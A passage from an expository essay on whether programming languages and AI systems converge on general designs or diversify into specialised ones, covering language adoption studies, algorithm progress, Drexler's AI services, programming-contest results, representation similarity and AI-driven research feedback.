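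Programmers' choices on SourceForge fit this account. On average, with each starting language counted equally, programmers kept the same language for their next project 18% of the time and moved to one of the six most popular languages 52% of the time. Programmers were not limited to the languages they had learned when young. In the survey, 21% of respondents had learned the main language of their latest project while working on it, and older programmers knew about as many languages as younger ones.

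Copying alone can produce much of this pattern. In *A cultural diffusion model for the rise and fall of programming languages* (2015), complexity researchers Valverde and Solé used a simple model in which programmers adopt languages that others use, or drop them. It reproduced the statistics of how languages spread and decline. So most people settling on one language would be poor evidence that it is the best possible design.

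### A family tree with bursts

New languages have tended to arrive in bursts. In *Punctuated equilibrium in the large-scale evolution of programming languages* (2015), Valverde and Solé built a family tree of 347 languages that appeared between 1952 and 2010. They took each language's earlier influences from Wikipedia and used a measure of similarity to identify the most influential parent. They recorded the other influences separately, as exchanges between branches.

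The tree has two main branches of very unequal size: imperative languages, in which a program is a sequence of steps, and functional languages, in which a program is built from functions that turn inputs into outputs. Crafa's *Modelling the Evolution of Programming Languages* (2015) links the two main bursts to the beginnings of structured programming in the 1950s and 1960s and to the personal computer in the 1980s. Valverde and Solé's own summary, *Modeling the Evolution of Programming Languages*, also ties the bursts to new technological and social niches.

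A burst in this tree reflects how many new languages people designed, not how widely they were used. The sample is also a small and probably unrepresentative part of the thousands of catalogued languages, because it includes only those that someone considered worth a Wikipedia entry.

Valverde and Solé also saw convergence. Languages on both branches had become object-oriented, meaning that programmers organise a program into "objects" that combine data with the operations on it. Crafa objected that this finding came partly from drawing the languages' history as a tree. C++, for example, took most of its form from C and its object-oriented features from Simula, an older language. If a tree gives C++ only one parent, C, objects seem to have appeared on that branch independently. A network can include both parents and show that C++ borrowed objects from Simula.

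If many designers had invented objects independently, that would suggest that good solutions to programming problems tend to be alike and that somebody would have found this one sooner or later. Borrowing is much weaker evidence for either claim, because one invention can spread everywhere through imitation.

### Features that spread between languages

Automatic memory management is a clear case of such borrowing. A program takes up memory as it runs, and in C the programmer has to write instructions to release it. If programmers forget, the program gradually fills the memory, and if they release something too early, the program may overwrite data it still needs. Lisp, a language from the late 1950s, instead came with a garbage collector, which finds data the program can no longer reach and frees the space.

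Chatley and colleagues trace garbage collection from Lisp and Smalltalk to Java and C#, which made it normal in commercial software. C and C++ kept manual control of memory because garbage collection takes time and memory that some devices don't have to spare. Rust, a newer language, avoids most of this trade-off by checking, before a program runs, that it will use memory safely. So two other approaches are still used, even though garbage collection has been very successful.

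Functions that a program can pass as values took longer to spread. Suppose a shop wants to take 10% off every price in a list. In the older style, the programmer writes a loop that fetches each price, changes it and stores the result. In the functional style, the programmer writes a small function, "take off 10%", and passes it to a ready-made routine that applies it to the whole list. Lisp could do this from early on, but C++ had no convenient way to write such functions until 2011, and Java had none until 2014. *The role of concurrency in an evolutionary view of programming abstractions* (2015), also by Crafa, treats Java's change as an adaptation to new conditions.

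Convergence has gone less far on types, the labels that mark a value as, for example, a number or text. Some languages check types before a program runs, which catches mistakes early, and others check them during the run, which makes quick scripts easier to write. Chatley and colleagues describe a shift towards languages that check during the run as the web made JavaScript and PHP popular. But Facebook later added types to its million lines of PHP and created a new language, Hack, in the process, so the feature spread while the number of languages grew.

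Programmers also combine specialised languages rather than replacing them with a general one. A typical website uses HTML for its content, CSS for its appearance and JavaScript for its behaviour, and often uses another language to query a database. When Meyerovich and Rabkin counted every language in a project, rather than only the main one, HTML and CSS were among the top three. Chatley and colleagues argue that attempts at a universal language have often failed because a language that supports every style becomes too complex to learn and use well.

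### Backus's complaint and parallel chips

Languages also look alike because most were designed for the same kind of machine. John Backus, who had led the team behind the early language Fortran, argued in his lecture *Can Programming Be Liberated from the von Neumann Style?* (1978) that conventional languages copy the stored-program computer. A variable imitates a memory cell, and an instruction such as "add 1 to c" imitates fetching a number, changing it and storing it again. Data move between memory and processor one word at a time, and Backus thought this bottleneck had limited how programmers thought as well as how computers worked.

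One of Backus's examples was to multiply two lists of numbers pair by pair and add up the results. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 6, 5, 4, the answer is 6 + 10 + 12 = 28. A conventional program sets a total to zero, then goes through the pairs in order, adding each product to the total. Backus's alternative combined three operations on whole lists: pair up the numbers, multiply each pair, and add the products.

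The difference matters when there are many processors. With 1,000 pairs, the conventional program describes 1,000 updates in a row. With Backus's version, 1,000 processors could do all the multiplications at once and then add the products two by two in ten rounds. A compiler can often make a loop this simple run in parallel the same way, but this is much harder when a loop changes data that other parts of the program are using.

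While single cores kept getting faster, most programmers had little reason to change their style. After 2005 they needed to use several cores, and functions that do not alter shared data became more attractive because different cores can run them safely at the same time. Google's MapReduce used such functions to process data on many machines. If one machine failed, another could repeat its share of the work without undoing anything.

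Backus was therefore right that the functional style is useful, but purely functional languages did not replace the mainstream languages, which instead absorbed some of their features. CUDA and OpenCL, two of the main languages for GPUs, extend C, which belongs to the tradition Backus attacked. Chatley and colleagues list three common tools for parallel programs on CPUs and five for GPUs, and say that support for parallelism "has converged less than we might have hoped". The same change in hardware made ordinary languages more similar and led to a new set of specialised ones.

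### Do AI coding tools narrow the choice?

AI models that write code could change why people choose a language. Programmers who let a model write the code need less experience with the language, which should help rare languages. But models are trained on existing code, far more of which is in popular languages.

*A Taxonomy of Programming Languages for Code Generation* (2026) estimates what models can learn from by combining several large collections of code and removing duplicate files, which leaves 646 languages. It then counts the tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, in each language to estimate how much of it a model is likely to have been trained on. Models encounter hundreds of languages in training, but a few files are not enough to make a model good at one.

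Some evidence suggests that models favour what is already popular. Twist and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Love Python*, asked eight models to start projects that needed high performance, for which Python is usually a poor choice. They used Python in 58% of cases and never used Rust. Newer models may use other languages, and a programmer can specify a language, but many users will probably accept the default.

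GitHub reported that in August 2025 TypeScript overtook both Python and JavaScript to become the language with the most contributors on its site, so actual use has not simply moved to Python. TypeScript is JavaScript with types added, so it can catch some of a model's mistakes before the program runs. That may have helped it grow, but popular web tools had also started to create new projects in TypeScript by default, so AI is not the only cause.

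Measuring popularity has also become harder. IEEE Spectrum's *The Top Programming Languages 2025* (2025) found that people posted only 22% as many questions a week on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, as they had in 2024. They were asking AI models in private instead. If questions about Fortran fall by three-quarters, rankings that rely on public questions can no longer show whether fewer people use Fortran or its users are just asking elsewhere.

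AI could have a larger effect on ports, translations of existing programs into another language. Crafa notes that much financial software is still in COBOL because a port might introduce errors that its owners cannot tolerate, so they keep the old core and build a modern interface around it. A model can make the translation much less work, but somebody still has to check that the new program does what the old one did. This is fairly easy with a good set of automatic tests, but much harder for a bank's forty-year-old program if other systems depend on its undocumented quirks.

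Easy porting could reduce the variety of languages, for example by letting a company abandon COBOL, or increase it, by letting users of a small language translate the libraries they lack from Python. Cassano and colleagues (2024) had a model translate Python functions into five less common languages, including OCaml and Racket, and kept only the translations that passed tests. Models trained on these translations got better at those languages. This reduces the disadvantage of having little existing code, but it doesn't give people a reason to want a rare language. That reason would have to come from the language's design, which mattered little to the programmers in Meyerovich and Rabkin's survey.

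### Does software improve as fast as hardware?

Growing computing power can lead to a singularity only if software can make good use of it. Niklaus Wirth, who designed the language Pascal, thought that programmers were wasting it. In *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995), he popularised the complaint, now known as Wirth's law, that software gets slower faster than hardware gets faster. He recalled that around 1970 a text editor could fit into 8,000 bytes of memory, while editors in 1995 needed a hundred times as much.

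If a chip becomes 100 times faster but a program does 50 times as much work for the same task, the task runs only twice as fast. This certainly happens, but Wirth's law is a complaint rather than a measured rate. His example concerns memory, not speed, and the later editors could do more. Some of the extra work is also deliberate. Garbage collection uses computing time to save programmers' time, which is often worthwhile when chips are cheap.

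Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, predicted in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that no single development would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. He divided their work into essential work, which is deciding exactly what the software should do and how its parts fit together, and accidental work, such as expressing those decisions in a particular language. If a fraction a of the work is accidental, a tool that removes all of it multiplies productivity by 1/(1 − a). Removing half the work doubles productivity, and a tenfold gain would require at least 90% of the work to be accidental. Brooks thought earlier inventions, including high-level languages, had already removed most of the accidental work.

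He also pointed out that hardware was unusual. He estimated that its performance for a given price had improved a millionfold in 30 years, or about 58% a year, which no other technology had matched. Software that improved tenfold in a decade would gain about 26% a year, which is fast by ordinary standards, but it would still fall far behind hardware.

The limit in Brooks's formula applies only to tools that leave the essential work unchanged. An AI model that also helps work out requirements and designs could exceed it. The formula still explains why a model that writes code instantly may not make a team much faster if the team spends most of its time deciding what to build.

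In 1998, Todd Proebsting, a compiler researcher at Microsoft, estimated how quickly his field was making programs faster. Compilers can optimise a program by rearranging it to run faster. Proebsting assumed that typical programs ran about four times as fast with optimisation as without it, and that this reflected 36 years of research. A fourfold gain is two doublings, so compiler research had doubled program speed every 18 years, equivalent to about 4% a year. He estimated that hardware improved by roughly 60% a year.

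This is a rough estimate from two round numbers. It also leaves out that good compilers let people write in a convenient language without losing much speed, which may be their main benefit. But even a sixteenfold gain, instead of a fourfold one, would come to only 8% a year.

### Algorithms

Algorithms, the step-by-step methods that programs use, have a much better record than compilers. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) uses 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each for solving one problem, such as sorting a list. It counts an algorithm as an improvement if, in the worst case, the number of steps grows more slowly with the size of the problem, n.

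Suppose one sorting method takes n² steps and another takes n × log₂ n. For 1,000 items, the first takes a million steps and the second about 10,000, so the second is about 100 times as fast. For a million items, it is about 50,000 times as fast. The speedup from a better algorithm therefore grows with the size of the problem, whereas doubling a chip's speed halves the running time at any size.

The table gives Sherry and Thompson's results for three problem sizes, with doubling times calculated from their median rates. They compared the algorithms' rates of improvement with the growth of processor speed on a standard benchmark between 1978 and 2017.

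| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% | 12 years |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% | 5 years |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% | 2.8 years |

The median family overtakes hardware only at a problem size of about a trillion, but families vary widely. Just under half improved little or not at all, even on large problems. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, mostly because someone found a method whose number of steps doesn't grow exponentially. One example is the problem of arranging a search tree so that look-ups are as quick as possible, for which the obvious method takes exponential time. In 1959, Gilbert and Moore found a method that takes about n³ steps, and in 1971 Donald Knuth reduced this to about n². In the same year, for trees that keep all their items at the ends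 of the branches, Hu and Tucker reduced it to about n log n, which is still the best known growth rate for an exact solution.

An algorithm that is faster on paper can be useless in practice if each step hides a huge constant amount of work, as with some famous methods for multiplying matrices. Sherry and Thompson checked for this problem by reconstructing the full number of steps for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families, and found that the constants had hardly grown. Their estimates are therefore probably sound for most of the algorithms they cover.

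The yearly averages are also misleading because algorithms improve in rare jumps. After the first algorithm, each family had only 1.44 improvements on average. Once Hu and Tucker brought their problem down to n log n, nobody could make another jump as large. Progress has slowed since the 1970s, when researchers started 23 new families and improved 34% of the existing ones. Sherry and Thompson suggest that the easy discoveries may have run out, some algorithms may already be optimal, or researchers may have turned to approximate methods.

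Sorting shows how firm such a limit can be. Any method that sorts by comparing pairs of items needs at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case to sort a million items. Merge sort, which von Neumann devised in 1945, needs at most 19 million. Even a superintelligent programmer could reduce that maximum by less than 3%, though it might find a way to avoid sorting the list at all.

We can infer little about AI from such limits, however, because the study covers only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer. A neural network that recognises speech or writes code has no such guarantee, and there is usually no proof of the best result it could achieve. Progress in training neural networks could be much faster than progress in sorting, or could stop sooner.

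These records also leave out the amount of research behind each improvement, which Solomonoff's argument depends on. Wirth, Brooks, Proebsting, and Sherry and Thompson all describe software that people improved, but none of them measured how much more research each new gain required. Bloom and colleagues did measure this for chips.

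## Is AI moving towards one general system or many specialised ones?

AI methods have converged, and a single model can do a much wider range of tasks than earlier systems. The same basic neural-network design is now used for text, images and proteins. But developers still turn general models into many specialised products, and specialising often improves performance. In programming contests, which allow the most direct comparison, special training and hand-built strategies greatly improve a given model's results. Even so, a newer general model has beaten the specialised version of its predecessor.

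### Would specialised machines win in the market?

Some sceptics of the singularity make an economic case for specialisation by comparing AI with the division of labour. People automated arithmetic with mechanical calculators, then logic, accounting and typesetting. Each had its own period of rapid growth, but none of the machines became more generally intelligent. These sceptics conclude that AI will remain a collection of machines that each excel at one task and are useless at everything else. Even if somebody built a general intelligence, they argue, specialised machines would easily beat it in the market.

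The comparison supports a weaker conclusion, because an economy full of specialists can run on one general design. A surgeon and a lawyer do different jobs with the same kind of brain, and differ mostly in their training. Customers also pay for breadth, since a search engine that answers questions about anything is worth more than one that only covers cars.

Whether it is cheaper to automate tasks with one general model or many specialised ones depends on the number of tasks. Suppose training a general model costs F, adapting it to each task costs a, and training a separate model for each task costs s. For n tasks, the general model costs F + na and the separate models cost ns, so the general model is cheaper when n exceeds F/(s − a). If F is $1 billion, a is $1 million and s is $20 million, the general model is cheaper for 53 or more tasks. Developers call a general model adapted this way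 a foundation model.

Running costs favour specialisation, because a model that only translates can be much smaller than one that also writes programs. If a general model costs one cent per request and a small translation model a tenth of a cent, a company that spends $1 million on developing the small model recovers its money after about 111 million requests. A popular translation service would reach that number quickly, but a law firm's internal tool probably never would. Rare tasks therefore tend to stay with general models, much as rare calculations stay on CPUs.

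The sceptics also argue that machines can learn only where a computer can simulate the task accurately. A program can evolve new electronic circuits by trial and error because software can predict how each circuit will behave, but nobody can simulate most of the world nearly as well. Language models have weakened this argument, because they learned a great deal about the world from text that people had written. The argument still helps explain why training by trial and error works so well for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

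### Is intelligence a single thing?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a more philosophical case for specialisation in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium in 2017. He argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus on one scale of intelligence. Kelly thought human intelligence was also specialised, because it evolved to help one species survive on one planet.

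Kelly also argued that every engineering design involves trade-offs, so a machine that does everything will do each thing worse than a machine built for that purpose. After 200 years of industry, machines as a group can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. Kelly expected AI to develop similarly, into many new kinds of mind that are different from human minds but not superior to them.

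*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, leaves open whether intelligence has many dimensions but rejects Kelly's conclusion. It gives the example of playing centre field in baseball, which requires running, throwing, hitting and other skills. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than the reply's author at all of them, so nobody needs a single scale to say who is the better player. Machines could surpass people in the same way, one dimension after another, with no single moment at which they overtook us. A reader objected that people know which skills make a good centre fielder but have no comparable list for intelligence.

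The reply is right about the logic, but it does not show that one mind is likely to be better at everything. Suppose two minds differ in ten unrelated abilities, and each is equally likely to be ahead in any of them. A given mind would be ahead in all ten in only one of every 1,024 comparisons, on average. If minds that are better at one ability tend to be better at the others, one mind would be ahead in all ten much more often.

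Kelly's engineering argument is strongest when the general and specialised systems have the same budget. A general system with far more computing power can beat a specialised one, just as a chess program on an ordinary laptop now plays better than Deep Blue did with its special chips. A specialised system may still be better value if it is cheap.

### General intelligence as a collection of services

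In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that a large collection of specialised AI services could be generally intelligent even if none of its parts were. Customers want particular services, such as translation or spacecraft design, and no single service needs every ability. They also keep wanting new services, so somebody needs a general ability to create them.

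Drexler proposed that AI could provide this ability as a service too. Some systems would interpret a customer's request and suggest designs, while others would build and test the product or monitor it in use. Together, enough of these systems could eventually do any task that a single general machine could. He called this model comprehensive AI services and wrote that "comprehensive" meant effectively the same as "general" in artificial general intelligence.

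One of his examples shows that a specialised job may require very broad knowledge. A translation system would do better with knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, because people write about all of these, but it would still only translate text.

Drexler saw little reason to put all these abilities into one agent that modifies itself. Engineers can test and reuse separate components, or have one system check another's work. A single agent would need the same functions inside it, where they would be harder to inspect. He still expected people to build such agents unless someone actively stopped them, because so many wanted to. His model also includes AI services that speed up AI research, so it allows for rapid progress with specialised systems.

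Companies sell language models as services and adapt them to particular jobs, as Drexler expected. But one model can translate, summarise and write programs without anyone having built a separate component for each task. This weakens his argument that a single general system would be more complicated to develop than a collection of services.

Drexler renewed the case for specialisation in 2025 with *Orchestrating Intelligence*, which describes systems where one model divides up a job and directs specialised agents, so that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". Such systems are increasingly common, but their underlying technology isn't always diverse, because the directing model and the agents can be copies of one model with different instructions.

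The argument continues partly because people disagree about what "general" means. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun, complain that people often talk about AGI without agreeing on a definition. They want AI to specialise and be adaptable, but many people would call a system general if it could quickly adapt to any speciality.

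### Problems without shortcuts

Another argument for specialisation is that much of the world is too complicated for any general theory. Physicists can predict the paths of planets with a few equations, but biologists have no such equations for a cell, because cells evolved through a long series of accidents. Drug companies still spend billions of dollars on trials of drugs that turn out not to work.

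Some very simple systems seem to have the same property. Rule 30, which the physicist Stephen Wolfram studied in the 1980s, starts with a row of black and white cells and produces a new row at each step. A cell in the new row is black if, in the old row, either its left neighbour was black or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was black, but not both. Starting from a single black cell, the rule produces a pattern that looks random. As far as anyone knows, the only general way to work out a distant row is to work through the rows before it. Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility.

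If most important problems are like this, a superintelligence could not solve biology by thinking alone. It would have to try many possibilities and keep whatever worked. Supporters of this view expect many different AI systems, each adapted to its own surroundings, with people looking after them somewhat like gardeners.

The need for trial and error does not imply that the systems doing it must be specialised. Humans, for example, study both cells and discrete mathematics. A general system could also build specialised ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a general model, has written a narrow program of hand-tuned rules for playing the video game *Doom*. If such models can also decide which specialised programs to build and repair them when they fail, they could manage a collection of them.

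The argument does give a reason to expect slower progress in biology than in mathematics. An AI system can test millions of computer programs in the time it takes to run one clinical trial.

### The bitter lesson and the transformer

The best-known argument for generality is about methods. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), argued that general methods that use growing computing power eventually win "by a large margin". He drew on 70 years of AI research and gave four main examples.

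| Field | Approach based on human knowledge | What did better |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Rules based on how people understand the game | Massive search through possible moves |
| Go | Special features of the game, chosen to avoid search | Search, combined with learning from self-play |
| Speech recognition | Knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | Statistical models, and later deep learning |
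| Computer vision | Hand-designed ways to find edges and shapes | Neural networks that learn what to look for |

According to Sutton, researchers tend to build their own knowledge into AI systems because this works in the short term. Progress then levels off, and a simpler method that can use more computing power overtakes their approach. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem able to use any amount of computing power.

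Sutton's examples show that methods have converged, but not that systems have. Deep Blue used search, a general method, but it ran on special hardware and could only play chess. Later Go programs learned by a method that also worked for other games, but a program trained on Go could play only Go. An engineer could fully accept Sutton's argument and still use general methods to build many specialised systems.

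Sutton also says the pattern depends on the falling cost of computation. If that cost falls more slowly, larger systems will take longer to overtake systems with built-in knowledge.

The transformer is the clearest case of convergence on one method since he wrote. Google researchers introduced this neural-network design in 2017 for translation. It divides text into tokens and represents each as a list of numbers. In a step called attention, it updates each token's numbers with information from other tokens, giving more weight to the more relevant ones.

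To process "it" in the sentence "The dog chased the ball until it burst", the network calculates a relevance score for each word. In a simplified example that counts only three words, "ball" might score 3, "dog" 1 and "chased" 0. The network turns each score x into eˣ and divides by the total, which gives weights of 84%, 11% and 4%. It then mixes the information from the three words in those proportions, so "it" takes on mostly information about the ball. The network repeats this scoring and mixing over many layers, and training adjusts the numbers that produce the scores.

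The tokens in this calculation don't have to be words. Researchers have divided images into small squares and treated each square as a token. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, applies attention to amino acids, the units that make up a protein. Before this, language, vision and biology researchers mostly used different designs, so an improvement in one field was less likely to help the others.

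AlphaFold shows that a shared method can produce a very specialised product. Its designers added parts that deal with the geometry of proteins, and it cannot write a letter or translate a sentence. A general model can run AlphaFold as a tool, which usually makes more sense than predicting a protein's shape on its own.

### General and specialised systems in programming contests

Programming contests offer a direct test because a computer can score every answer. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a report from OpenAI, compares a contest-specific system with two general models, o1 and its successor o3. o1 learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI then specialised o1 for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, and called the result o1-ioi.

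OpenAI made o1-ioi by giving o1 more reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems and adding a strategy designed by people. The strategy divided each problem into the subtasks that the judges score separately. For each subtask, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 possible solutions and 256 test inputs, and the system grouped solutions that gave identical outputs on all the tests. It ranked the groups using a learned scoring function and the test results. It then submitted up to 50 solutions per problem, the same limit as human contestants, starting with the hardest subtasks.

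OpenAI used a much simpler procedure for o3. The model wrote 1,024 solutions to each whole problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. During training, o3 had developed some checks of its own. It often wrote a slow but simple program and compared the outputs with those of its faster solution.

The table also gives results from simulated contests on Codeforces, a programming site that rates contestants much as chess federations rate players.

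| System | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 | not reported |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1,807 | 156, choosing submissions at random |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2,092 | not reported |
| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2,214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2,724 | 396 |

A gold medal required about 360 of the 600 points. Specialisation raised o1's Codeforces rating by 541 points, with about three-quarters of the gain coming from the strategy rather than the extra training. The next general model was rated 510 points higher than the specialised one. Under the standard chess rating formula, a player with a 510-point lead would be expected to score about 95% against the weaker player.

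This result compares a newer general model with an older specialised one, so it was not a controlled test of generality. OpenAI gave o3 more reinforcement learning than o1, and the o3 version tested on the IOI had also been trained on newer data. Similarly, CPUs once improved so fast that they overtook specialised chips within a few years. A company that specialises a model may gain a large lead that lasts only until the next general model is released.

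o1-ioi scored 362 points, just enough for gold, when it was allowed 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50. It had therefore written many of the solutions it needed, and its main problem with 50 submissions was choosing which ones to submit.

Later work shows that hand-built strategies are still useful. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used a similar method of grouping, ranking and submitting solutions to reach the gold-medal level at IOI 2025. They used gpt-oss-120b, a general OpenAI model that anyone can download.

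*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) measures the effect of specialisation more cleanly by testing a model before and after each step. The model initially scored 130 points. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of worked solutions raised the score to 280, and reinforcement learning raised it to 291. Five rounds of revising its solutions during the contest brought it to 468, above the gold threshold of 438.3. Specialised training therefore added 161 points, and the revision strategy added another 177.

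All the specialised systems in these comparisons began as general language models. Developers are therefore often deciding whether to spend money adapting a general model, rather than whether to build a specialised one instead. The results may not carry over to medicine or law, where a computer can rarely check whether the advice was correct, so developers cannot generate 10,000 answers and easily discard the bad ones.

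### Do abilities rise together?

If abilities rise together, a single system is more likely to be best at many things, as the Princeton reply suggested. OpenAI's report contains a small example. The general models GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1 scored 808, 1,258 and 1,673 on Codeforces. They finished in the same order on 65 larger projects meant to resemble industrial programming, where o1 solved 64% at the first attempt. Training that improved their reasoning helped with both contest puzzles and more ordinary software.

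Researchers can look for such patterns across many models with factor analysis, a method that psychologists developed for intelligence tests. It finds the hidden quantities, called factors, that best account for the scores on many tests. If one factor explained every score perfectly, a model's score in law could be predicted from its score in programming. Studies of language models generally find that a few factors, often including one large one, explain most of the differences between models' scores.

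This is evidence against Kelly's view for current language models, but it does not prove that they have a single underlying ability. Developers usually spend more on each new model and try to improve all of its published scores, so abilities would rise together even if each depended on separate work. A more convincing experiment would be to train a model further on programming alone and see whether it also improved at law.

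The choice of tests matters too. Most benchmarks for language models use text and have answers that are easy to mark, so they would not measure a squirrel's memory for acorns or AlphaFold's ability to predict protein structures. A large common factor among such tests is weak evidence of how abilities are related outside them.

### Do different models represent the world alike?

Models might also converge internally, even when different companies train them on different data. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and inputs it treats as similar get similar lists. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as image models and language models get larger, they increasingly treat the same things as similar. The researchers suggested that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality,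 and named the idea after Plato's ideal forms.

Their test used 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their accompanying text. For each image, an image model found the ten most similar images, its nearest neighbours, and a language model separately found the ten nearest neighbours of the matching text. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical lists).

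In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found a score of 0.135 for one pair of models on this collection. On average, only 1.35 of the ten neighbours matched, though random lists would have shared about 0.1. When the researchers searched 15 million images and captions instead, the score fell to 0.008, or fewer than one shared neighbour in a hundred.

The larger collection makes the test harder because it contains much closer matches. For a photograph of a car, the image model may pick cars in the same pose, while the language model picks captions about the same make of car. In the small collection, both may pick any car because there is nothing closer. Some fall in the score is therefore unsurprising, but the harder test does not explain all of it, because matches from pairs of image models, or pairs of language models, still agreed as the collection grew.

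Koepke and colleagues concluded that image and language models represent broad categories similarly but arrange the details differently. Agreement stayed stable as the collection grew when they always compared the nearest 1% of items. They also found that recent, stronger language models no longer matched image models better than their predecessors did, contrary to what the hypothesis would suggest.

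*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found problems with how researchers measure similarity between models' representations. Many measures give higher scores to wider networks, which use longer lists of numbers, even when the representations are unrelated. Deeper networks also tend to score higher, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models allow 2,304, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

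They corrected for this by shuffling the pairs, so that an image of a car might be matched with a caption about a castle. Any similarity that remained was due to chance. They repeated this many times and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. After the correction, the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of representations largely disappeared. Models still placed the same items close together, though not at the same distances.

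Koepke and colleagues doubt that even this agreement is very detailed. In a collection of about 1,000 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours may share little beyond their broad category. On this view, both groups found the same coarse agreement.

Similar designs may account for some of the similarity between models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. On a scale where 1 means identical, trained models had an average similarity of 0.612, while untrained models with random parameters scored 0.864. The measure gives wide networks higher scores, so the exact values should be treated with caution. Still, if learning were the main cause of the similarity, one would expect the trained models to be more alike than the untrained ones.

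The trained models' representations were most similar in the early stages, where the models process the input, and less similar in later stages, where they reason towards an answer. The representations were also most similar on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Similar representations of a question therefore do not mean that models will reason about it in the same way or answer it correctly.

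*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", across designs and types of data and even between models and the human brain. But it says researchers have not agreed on what the models are converging towards. Much of the dispute is about how similar models must be to count as converging. There is good evidence that they share broad categories, but only weak evidence for a single detailed picture of the world.

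### Do they make the same mistakes?

Two models can give the same answers even if they work differently inside. Koepke and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models behaved alike but had different internal representations. Researchers therefore have to measure agreement between answers separately from similarity between representations.

Counting matching answers can be misleading, because accurate models have to agree on most questions. If two models each answer 90% of a test correctly, they must both be right on at least 80% of the questions. Their mistakes are more informative. On a test with four options per question, two such models with independent errors would both be wrong on 1% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on about 0.3%. If they gave the same wrong answer on 3%, that would be about nine times the rate expected by chance. Some of the excess could come from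 confusing questions or errors in the answer key, and some from similar training data.

Drexler's proposal relies on separate AI systems to check one another, so it is weaker if they make the same mistakes. Suppose two systems each miss 10% of the faults in a design. If they miss faults independently, only 1% get past both, but if they miss exactly the same ones, the second check catches nothing new. Buying the two systems from different companies does not guarantee independence, especially if both companies adapted the same foundation model.

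### Many products from a few suppliers

The fast-growing cost of the largest training runs tends to concentrate the supply of foundation models in a few companies. A small company can't keep up with that cost, but it can adapt a model that someone else has trained.

Models that anyone can download make specialised systems easier to build. A company can develop one without first training a foundation model, as Samadi and colleagues at Nvidia did when they used an OpenAI model for their gold-medal system. Such releases increase the variety of products, but many of those products share a foundation model. If 1,000 companies each built an assistant on one of five foundation models, with equal numbers using each, a fault in one model could affect 200 products.

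## Does AI speed up AI research enough to cause runaway progress?

AI already speeds up AI research. In November 2026, outside investigators concluded that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because AI was helping with the research. But runaway progress requires each improvement to speed up research so much that the next one arrives sooner, even if nobody adds people or chips. An estimate from September 2026 implies that the feedback was a little over half as strong as runaway progress requires, but the data are so poor that the true figure could be above or below that threshold.

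### When does the feedback run away?

Economists often describe research with one equation. Let A be the quality of AI software, L the amount of research labour and c a constant. Then

dA/dt = c × L^a × A^b

The exponent a measures how much extra labour helps. If a is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. In practice a is probably lower, because some researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how past progress affects new progress. When b is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls if the number of researchers stays fixed, because good ideas get harder to find.

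Now suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of chips, and software that is twice as good does the work of twice as many researchers. L is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes dA/dt = C × A^(a+b), where C is another constant. This has the same form as the rule for hyperbolic growth, with ε equal to a + b − 1. The percentage growth rate keeps rising if a + b is greater than 1, stays constant if it equals 1, which is exponential growth, and falls if it is less than 1.

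When b is below 1, we can rewrite the condition a + b > 1 in terms of a single number. Subtracting b from both sides gives a > 1 − b, and dividing by 1 − b, which is positive, gives a/(1 − b) > 1. This ratio is r, the returns to research, which is the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Researchers can estimate r from past data. For example, if the number of human researchers doubles every two years and their software doubles every year, r is 2.

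The table compares r = 0.7 with r = 1.3 after AI has taken over the research, assuming a = 1 and a first doubling that takes a year.

| Doubling of A | Time taken, r = 0.7 | Total time, r = 0.7 | Time taken, r = 1.3 | Total time, r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
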